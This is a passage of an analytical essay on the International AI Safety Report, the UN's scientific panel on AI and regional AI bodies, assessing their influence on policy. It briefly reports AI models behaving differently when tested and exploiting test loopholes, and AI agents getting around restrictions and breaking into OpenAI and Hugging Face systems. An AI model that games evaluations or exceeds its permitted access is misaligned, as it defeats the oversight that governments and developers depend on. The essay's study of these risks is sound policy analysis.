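The International AI Safety Report began with a request from governments, unlike the African Academy of Sciences' paper on research data. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of the most advanced AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the language models behind chatbots. It reviews research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can reduce those risks.

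### A chair with the last word

The British government wrote the rules for the report in early 2024 and said in a press release that IPCC practice had inspired them. The rules differ from the IPCC's most importantly in who controls the text. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording. Each nation that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If members disagree, the chair decides, and the losing side can ask for a footnote or an appendix. Governments do not approve the summary line by line, and the report is not allowed to recommend policies.

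The report can respond quickly to new developments. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results showing that its new model, o3, did far better than earlier models at programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note telling readers that AI had become more capable since its risks were assessed. The IPCC could hardly have acted as quickly, since its member governments have spent six meetings arguing over a timetable.

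The drawback is that governments have less of a stake in the result than in an IPCC summary. A minister can truthfully say that the country's nominee to the AI panel only gave technical feedback. The report also still belongs to Britain, which holds the copyright and runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this arrangement as lasting until the report finds a permanent international home.

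Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the draft, so the claim on the same page that industry and governments had no influence over the content is too strong. But the writers could reject the companies' comments, and no company or government could veto a sentence.

The authors have timed each main edition for a summit:

| Edition | Published | Experts | Summit |
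|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | Paris, February 2025 |
| Two short updates | October and November 2025 | | |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 | Delhi, February 2026 |

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) often took no firm view, because scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the risks. The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is more specific and includes forecasts and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It is also narrower. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI that escapes human control.

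### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes a long time to collect. Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

An early law requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release could go wrong. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If the law relied on a particular test, a dangerous model could therefore pass, giving everyone false confidence in it.

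Biological weapons illustrate the danger of waiting for conclusive evidence of misuse, which would require an actual attempt to make one, or something close to it. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. The companies released the models with extra safeguards even though they had no proof that anyone would misuse them.

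One way around the dilemma is an "if-then" commitment, which India's technology minister singled out in a foreword to the 2026 report. A company or regulator decides in advance which safeguards it will require if a model shows a certain ability, so the safeguards impose a burden only once there is evidence of that ability. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the test has to detect the ability.

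The evidence dilemma describes the problem fairly but does not help a government decide whether acting too early or too late would be worse. That depends on how much harm is possible and whether a bad rule is easy to repeal, and the International AI Safety Report leaves those judgements to politicians. European governments chose to act early when they agreed the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur. The idea has at least spread, since the UN's own AI panel, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same dilemma in its first report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

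### Paris and Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the first real opportunity for the full report to affect a decision. France's AI minister, whose government hosted the summit, had co-signed a foreword recommending the report as a tool to inform policy. Yet the summit's final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) does not mention the report, which had come out twelve days earlier. The statement acknowledges work by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. It also praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and reaffirms the plan for a UN scientific panel.

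Twelve days was probably too little time for the report to change the text, since diplomats usually negotiate such statements over weeks or months. But the interim report had been available since the previous May, and the text does not clearly reflect its findings either.

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that Vance also criticised partnerships with "authoritarian" regimes, evidently referring to China, which signed. A British spokesperson later said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The two governments had nearly opposite complaints, and neither was about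 the report, whose secretariat Britain was funding at the time.

The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The report's press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said its findings would inform the discussions there. They may have done so, but they do not appear in the summit's declaration. The text in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not mention the report or use the words "safety" or "risk". Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of industry-led voluntary measures. Most of the rest concerns access to computing power, skills, energy and economic growth. Governments "take note" of several voluntary platforms and playbooks, the same phrase that African foreign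 ministers had used for the gene-drive analysis.

This time the United States signed the declaration, along with Britain, China and 84 other countries. The day before it appeared, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes the declaration as nonbinding, so endorsing it did not require the United States to give up that position.

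The report did not reach even the first level of influence in either summit text. Governments had created it at a summit and kept receiving it at summits, but the hosts had turned to other subjects. Neither summit had an agenda item that required governments to respond to the findings.

### The same people in Brussels, Sacramento and Singapore

The case that the report influenced policy is stronger where its authors also helped to write that policy. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how they can comply. Independent experts led the drafting. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the January 2025 report, was one of the vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a senior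 adviser to both full editions, chaired the group on how companies should govern themselves.

With that much overlap, a footnote citing the report would add little, because Bengio could bring its findings into the drafting without one. But the overlap also makes it nearly impossible to separate the report's influence from that of the people who wrote it. The drafting groups started work in the autumn of 2024, before the first full edition was out, and the experts had opinions about safety testing before they joined either project.

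The code's legal basis is the AI Act, which did not depend on the report. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim edition. The Act also uses a central term, "systemic risks", differently. In the report, these risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, such as lost jobs, whereas Bengio and colleagues note that the Act applies the term to models that could cause large-scale harm. The code's drafters had to use the Act's definition. The report may have helped them fill in the details, but an EU code for these models would exist without it.

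In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill as too sweeping and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report cites the International AI Safety Report and uses its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer were both lead writers of the California report. Bommasani also wrote for both full editions of the international report, and Singer joined its team for the 2026 edition.

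Three months later the legislature passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In the law's opening findings, the legislature credits the Californian expert group. The international report therefore influenced the law indirectly, through the state's experts, which puts this case at level three with that qualification.

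The third test of cause weakens the link between the international report and SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, which he introduced in February 2024, three months before the interim report. Several companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so requiring them was an obvious compromise after the veto. The Californian experts probably made SB 53 easier for the governor to sign. The international report helped them by providing an organised summary of the evidence and a set of categories, but another good literature review might have served as well.

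The clearest follow-up to the report is a research agenda. In April 2025 Singapore's government invited scientists from companies, universities and government institutes to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus explicitly built on the January 2025 report. Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls itself a complement to the international report. Bengio sat on its steering committee. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of its three lead writers, had worked on the report, and Stephen Clare, who co-led the writing of the report's February 2026 edition, also contributed to the new consensus.

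The Singapore Consensus easily passes the first two tests of cause, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues state that it is "not a policy document". It would affect technology policy only if it informed a decision such as which research a government funds.

One change between the two versions shows how hard it is to trace an idea through overlapping teams. The 2025 Consensus had three areas of research: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version added "societal resilience", which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other institutions for the failures that safeguards do not prevent. The international report had gained a section on the same subject three months before the Singapore meeting, so the new research area could have come from there. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues instead say that a growing number of incidents had shown prevention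 to be insufficient, and that would explain the change in both documents.

### What panel membership brought to other governments

Twenty-nine countries had nominees on the advisory panel in 2026, and China was the only major AI power among them. They included three countries in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), three in South-East Asia (Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore) and three in Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico), but none in the Caribbean. Besides commenting on drafts, panel members are to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of members from July 2025.

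Some nominees were well placed to influence government decisions. Nigeria's nominee, Olubunmi Ajala, advised the minister responsible for the digital economy, and Kenya's nominees came from the ministry that handles AI policy. Brazil chose a computer science professor, who had more independence but no direct part in government decisions. By July 2025, Kenya had changed its nominee, and the seats of Australia and the Philippines were empty.

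The main AI plans of these governments mostly took shape too early for the full report to have prompted them:

| Country | Decision or plan | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | National AI strategy | 2020, three years before Bletchley |
| Brazil | AI bill | Introduced in May 2023, passed by the Senate in December 2024 |
| Nigeria | Draft national AI strategy | August 2024, after the interim report only |
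| Kenya | National AI strategy | Draft in mid-January 2025, two weeks before the full report; final version in March |
| Australia | Money for an AI safety institute | Late 2025, after the first full report |

Indonesia's nominee, Hammam Riza, had run the government agency that drew up the 2020 strategy, so he brought expertise from national policy to the panel. Brazil's senators could have read the interim report while they were amending their bill, but the bill's basic approach of setting stricter duties for riskier uses of AI was in place before the Bletchley summit and resembles the EU's. Kenya's officials had two months to add to their strategy after the full report came out, so the report may have led to late additions, but it cannot have been the reason for writing a strategy.

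Australia is the only case in the table where the full report clearly came before a spending decision. The government announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, with just under A$30 million in funding. The institute's role of testing advanced models and studying their risks fits the report's account of what governments lack. But Australia had already signed a statement supporting such institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up their own by then. Its allies' example and its Seoul commitment explain the decision at least as well as the report does.

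Australia has also promoted the report the most visibly. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) is a government web page that presents the findings and names four Australian organisations that contributed, along with the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. This is influence at level one, because the page makes the report easy for Australian officials to find but doesn't require anyone to use it.

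Officials in Nairobi or Jakarta also have less reason than those in London to find the report useful, because it has no regional chapters. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that risks may take different forms across regions because adoption, infrastructure and institutions vary. They report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also note that AI systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data. A health ministry considering a chatbot for rural clinics would want to know how much worse it performs in Hausa or Quechua, and whether patients would notice a wrong answer.

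The first full edition offered somewhat more, with sections on the "global AI R&D divide" (the concentration of AI research and development in a few countries), on bias, and on dependence on a handful of companies. None of these subjects has its own section in the 2026 edition, which narrowed the scope after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. A shorter list allows more careful work on each subject, but several of the dropped subjects concern countries that import their AI.

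None of the more than 30 people who wrote the 2026 edition lists an institution in Africa or Latin America. Brazilian and Chilean professors served as senior advisers, and the reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and companies from Rwanda and Kenya. Reviewers can correct errors about their region, but they can't easily add a chapter to the outline. The British government translated the summary of the 2025 edition into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, which helps officials in Mexico and Senegal but not those in Brazil.

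The International AI Safety Report is relevant to these countries despite its narrow scope. A bank in Lagos can suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack even if few Nigerians use chatbots, and a pandemic would spread beyond the country where it began. The report could show how such a cyberattack would affect a country with few security specialists, or which safeguards a small regulator has the resources to check.

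### Shared evidence while politics moved on

Defenders of the report can argue that it is too early to expect it to have led to laws. The IPCC was 30 years old when it published the report behind Britain's 2050 target, and the first full AI report is less than two years old. In the meantime, governments with little expertise have a free summary of a field in which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, companies have reasons to keep important information to themselves. Rwanda's government can't run its own tests on the most advanced American and Chinese models, but it can read what others found and ask a vendor better questions. Clare told China Daily that officials should prioritize understanding the situation better, whatever their position on policy.

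Some evidence supports this view. California's experts used the report's categories, and scientists from Chinese and American companies took part in the research agenda that grew out of it. Bengio thinks the debate has matured since 2023, when opinion and theory dominated it. These are level-two effects, and most of the testimony for them comes from people who worked on the report.

The opposing case is that governments lost interest in safety as the evidence accumulated. Britain called its summit at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit, but France later held an "Action" summit and India an "Impact" summit. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States had a nominee on the panel in 2025 but not in 2026. Bengio says US officials commented on drafts of the second report but declined to back the final version. Dario Amodei, who runs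 the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co.

The summit texts paid less attention to safety between 2023 and 2026, even as the findings became more worrying, with more signs of AI use in real cyberattacks and of models behaving differently when tested. Better evidence evidently did not prevent this decline. A change of government in Washington and competition for investment explain it much better than anything in the report.

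Governments also dealt with AI outside the summits. In the eight months after Paris, the Commission published its code and California enacted SB 53. The code had started from a legal duty and SB 53 from a governor's request, so in each case someone was waiting for expert advice and had to respond to it. The pollinator assessment had also had the most effect where a treaty body was ready to take it up.

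AI capabilities can also change faster than an annual report can track. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues were reporting that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A ministry drafting a cybersecurity rule from the February edition would have needed to revise its assumptions by the end of the summer.

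## The UN scientific panel on AI in its first year

In August 2025 the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to serve all 193 member states, most of which have no nominee on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. According to the UN panel's *FAQ*, the General Assembly asked it in resolution 79/325 for a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel can also publish shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. Unlike IPCC reports, its publications do not need approval from governments, and the UN does not review the findings.

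The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups at which the panel presents its report. Most of the bodies in the earlier cases had no regular meeting at which to present their work to governments. But no government has to respond to the panel's report, and the Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules.

### Forty members and a recorded vote

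An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 people, considering expertise, region, sex and government nominations. No country has more than two members. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

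Eight members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are African, and one is from Saint Kitts and Nevis in the Caribbean. Nationality is only a rough guide to where members work. According to the biographies in the panel's *Panel Members*, four of the eight Africans hold professorships in Europe or North America, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches in Missouri.

The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on its members. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

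The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The objection was to the UN dealing with AI at all, so choosing different scientists would not have resolved it. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, a large state-owned bank. Two American professors joined the panel despite their government's vote.

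### Should governments have a channel?

In 2025, negotiators argued over how close governments should be to the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel that governments could use to influence the panel.

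The developing countries' case was mainly about legitimacy. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate spoke for the bloc and asked for "full inclusion of developing countries" on the basis of sovereignty, equity and transparency, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. Oweke adds the practical argument that governments trust a scientific body when it responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances. A ministry is also more likely to find a panel's work useful if it helped to choose the questions.

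The richer countries were mainly concerned about credibility. Denmark's delegate told the Assembly that the European Union had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence. Scientists need to be free to report what governments would rather not hear, and governments that guide a panel's procedure can end up guiding its content. In 2014, for example, governments kept figures out of the IPCC's summary.

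The richer countries got most of what they wanted, though governments kept a few weaker ways to influence the panel. Guterres had to consider their nominations, the panel can update the General Assembly twice a year, and its members have said they are ready to take on new tasks from member states.

Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance and were also wary of the UN. Oweke reports that UN agencies compete for donors' money and for authority over AI, and sometimes lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative help, and did not want its digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

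The panel's named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. There is no sign that they influenced the text. But the three governments are among the rich ones that refused poorer governments a formal link, so their funding does little to strengthen the panel's legitimacy among those that wanted one.

### The preliminary report and the September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. By then, its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The panel warned above all that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, for example, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share.

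The report has a wider scope than the 2026 International AI Safety Report, covering jobs, schools, farming, children's rights and the environment, with some detail about poorer countries. It noted that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also miss local forms of misuse, such as an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that relies on mobile money. In India, AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, but saving patients' sight depended on clinics that were already there to treat them. That finding can help a health minister decide whether to buy the software or hire nurses first.

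The panel is not allowed to prescribe policies, but it did not always follow this rule. Its members wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and argued against barring minors from generative AI altogether. If government delegates had reviewed the text line by line, they would probably have removed both statements.

Governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, five days after the panel published its report. The gap was even shorter than the one between the International AI Safety Report and the Paris summit. The panel's report could inform speeches in Geneva, but few ministries could have used it to develop new positions in that time.

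On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Earlier in 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing had got around their restrictions and broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, an outside investigation and wider research.

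The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The brief offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. One is incident reporting, which would help because no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

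### What governments decided afterwards

At the July launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). There is no clear case so far of a government allowing, banning, funding or regulating an AI system because of either document. Five months is a short time for such a decision. The strongest responses have come from within the UN.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A first step could be to agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within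 a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from" and that they should use it to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The panel probably gave Guterres better arguments for a position he already held. His requests closely match its work. The July report describes the lack of common testing standards, and the September brief discusses incident reporting. But he had wanted international rules for AI long before the panel reported, and his own advisory body proposed both the panel and the Dialogue in 2024. The OpenAI incident was also public knowledge, so he could have called for incident reporting without reading the brief. A call from the Secretary-General is not binding, and a framework would need the agreement of governments,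 including the United States.

In late November a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. The draft supports the work of the panel and the Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Алешин's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), on a state broadcaster's site, quotes a Russian diplomat as saying that AI should not be the monopoly of a few states or companies and that developing countries need better access to it.

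The 57 votes against are poor evidence of opposition to the panel, whose appointments the EU had welcomed in February. EU members more likely objected to the Russian text or its sponsor. The 79 votes in favour are equally poor evidence that the panel's findings had any influence, because a committee vote is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, and governments can support a panel's work without acting on what it found. The vote does show that a scientific body can quickly become part of a diplomatic contest, even when governments have no say over its text.

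### How quickly a report goes out of date

The AI panel reports every year, much more often than the IPCC or IPBES, because AI changes faster than the climate or biodiversity. For a rough comparison, its July report cites a study that measured certain software tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. The length of the tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, the study found.

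If the trend continues, the growth over any period is:

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

If the length of the tasks doubles every seven months, it doubles about 1.7 times in a year (12 ÷ 7), making the tasks about 3.3 times as long.

| Time between reports | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| One year (UN panel) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Three years (IPBES assessment) | 35 times | 512 times |
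| Six years (IPCC cycle) | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times |

If the best AI system can do one hour of an expert's work when a panel finishes its report, the best system a year later would be able to do three to eight hours, depending on the trend. A reader of the report would underestimate the new system but still recognise it. After three years, the range would be one week to three months of work. After six years, it would be more than half a working year on the slower trend and about 130 years of one person's work on the faster one.

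The last number is not a reliable forecast, because few software tasks are that long and researchers could not time a person doing one. The trend could also slow or speed up. The panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months over the longer period and 4.6 months since October 2024. The measure covers only software work, although Le Poidevin's news report describes it as AI's "task complexity" in general. Gains in programming do not imply equal gains in other work, such as teaching children to read.

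Even so, the table is a strong argument against copying the IPCC's timetable. A government that regulated AI agents on the basis of a six-year-old assessment would be regulating systems that hardly anyone still used. A yearly report also dates quickly. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next report is due in time for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. In the ten months between the two reports, the tasks in question would become roughly three to six times as long. Some of the July findings were already old when they appeared, and the panel warned that certain test results on AI research were "a floor, not a ceiling" because models had improved since the tests.

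Briefs let the panel respond to events quickly. It published the one on AI agents less than three months after the incident ended. Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version.

Not all findings go out of date at the same rate, though. The table doesn't cover how quickly a country can train nurses or how long its language will remain rare in training data, and a slower panel could handle such subjects well. Faster reporting also doesn't make governments act faster. If a parliament takes three years to pass a law, the technology will have changed since the report by the time members vote, however quickly the panel wrote it.

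### Company ties, a loose definition and vague rules

Oweke doubts that the panel can stay independent of the technology industry, because four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. The list of members includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. He notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' unwelcome research.

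Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how developers build them. The four industry members are too few to control a text written by a panel of 40, and the report is critical of companies. It states that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Members must disclose their interests and promise not to take instructions from any employer or government, but these rules do not remove the conflict of interest. An employee may avoid a subject without being told to, and readers of the report cannot see which subjects the members left out.

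The panel describes AI systems as machines that, "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". This definition is also open to objection, because a legislator could not use it to decide which products a law covers. For instance, a program that refuses welfare claims under fixed rules does not learn, but it can harm a claimant as much as one that does. The panel's members would answer that what counts as AI keeps changing and that they are not drafting a law. They also state that they focus mainly on general-purpose AI.

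The report's balance between benefits and risks still has a problem. Two of its most impressive benefits, eye screening and protein structure prediction, come from systems built for one task, while most of the gravest risks come from chatbots and agents. A government could therefore restrict chatbots and agents without losing those two benefits. The panel explains the difference between the two kinds of system in its first chapter, but a reader who sees only the executive summary could easily miss this point.

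The third criticism concerns procedure. In the IPCC and IPBES, all member governments jointly set the rules for writing reports, handling conflicts of interest and settling disagreements. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and instead adopted a vague resolution that does not even explain how the panel should set its rules. After the vote in February, Britain's delegate urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result.

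The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. But the July report represents a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point, so it is hard to tell whether one person or fifteen doubted a particular finding. In the International AI Safety Report, a dissenter can ask for a footnote. The best argument for the panel's looser rules is that they let it start quickly. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the high degree of consensus that experts from different countries had reached in a very short time. However, the loose rules also leave governments that doubt the report with no agreed procedure to point to.

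### The case for two reports

A year before the UN created its panel, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued that no single assessment could do everything governments wanted from it. Including more countries wins political support but slows the work. Covering more topics attracts more governments but makes the result less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes much of the newest information, which companies hold. The paper drew on an expert workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an AI governance group at Oxford.

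They therefore proposed two reports:

| | UN report | Separate report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A broad range of AI issues, including benefits | Risks from advanced AI only |
| Who leads | Scientists and governments together, much as in the IPCC | Independent scientists |
| Timing | Every few years | Every year |
| Main strength | Political legitimacy | Speed and technical depth |

The second body would continue the British-led report under a permanent host, such as the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes. Pouget and colleagues wanted the two bodies to share advisers and hold joint events, but not to be so closely linked that one slowed the other down.

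The UN adopted the broad subject matter that Pouget and colleagues proposed, but not their division of labour. Its panel is independent of governments and reports every year. Pouget and colleagues had warned against nearly this combination, because a scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the discussion of risk and still not win the political support that comes from involving governments. The September brief suggests that the fear about risk was exaggerated, since the panel chose one of the most serious risks as its first special subject. The fear about political support looks better founded, because governments have welcomed and debated the panel but few have a stake in its conclusions.

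Giving governments a role would probably not have brought in the United States, the most important absentee. It rejected the UN's involvement in AI altogether and is also leaving the IPCC, where governments do have a role. A slower report might have won more commitment from developing countries, but it might also have stalled, as the IPCC's timetable has. Pouget and colleagues conceded that the IPCC model might be too ambitious and that later attempts to copy it had been less successful.

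The UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report are both written quickly by independent scientists, with Bengio in a leading role on each. The first cites the second, so they are not fully separate checks on each other. Nobody is writing a slower report that governments would help to shape, although that would be closer to what the developing countries asked for in 2025.

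## Proposals for AI risk panels outside the major AI powers

Governments in Africa, South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean have set up several regional bodies for AI since 2023. Most coordinate policy or encourage people to use AI. None of the main ones is a panel of scientists that reviews the evidence on AI risks and reports to governments. Researchers have proposed something close to that for Africa, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has promised a safety network that could do some of that reviewing and reporting.

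### An African council without a safety group

The African Union's foreign ministers endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It runs from 2025 to 2030 and recommends that governments write national strategies, train people, attract investment and reduce risks. Like other AU strategies, it is not binding. The AU's technology panel, APET, worked on an early draft with the AU's development agency in 2023. Unlike APET's gene-drive report, this work came before the policy decision, but the AU Commission prepared the final text. APET also covers many subjects besides AI.

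The Africa AI Council is newer and belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments that also includes companies and donors. *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (Capital Business, 2025) announced a 15-member council in February 2025. In November, Smart Africa's board, chaired by Rwanda's President Paul Kagame, formally established it to give "strategic, actionable recommendations", according to *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025). *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports that the council first met in person in early 2026.

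The council's main job is coordination. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* lists the council's fields as computing, data, skills, commercial uses and governance. By December 2026 it had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The governance group could take up safety, but no group focuses mainly on it.

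Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* proposes filling the gap with a temporary working group on safety and security, convened by the council. The group would advise the council and set up a permanent regional task force. Starting with a temporary group would cost little, and Smart Africa already brings the governments together.

On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to help the six groups. Officials, researchers and companies will work in short "sprints", each on one question that a working group has chosen. That is a sensible way to make advice relevant, but the participants will mainly exchange experience and are not scheduled to review research. Africapreneurs found no dates for the first sprints and no rules for choosing participants.

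Smaller African projects are also under way. Ministers of the East African Community have a draft regional AI strategy before them (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). A new advisory council will examine how AI policies affect public participation and democracy (Whitehead, 2026, *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*). African and European organisations have started a four-year project that combines research with advocacy (Whitehead, 2026, *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project*). The last two may produce useful evidence, but a minister who dislikes the findings could more easily dismiss them as campaigning.

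### ASEAN's safety network

ASEAN has gone further in its formal plans. In January 2025, its digital ministers backed a Malaysian plan for an AI safety network. Malaysia then studied its feasibility and consulted the other members. According to Development Asia (2026), the study was intended to institutionalise ethics, safety, governance and standards in the region. In the declaration of 26 October 2025, ASEAN (2025) aimed to unlock the potential of AI "while mitigating its associated risks".

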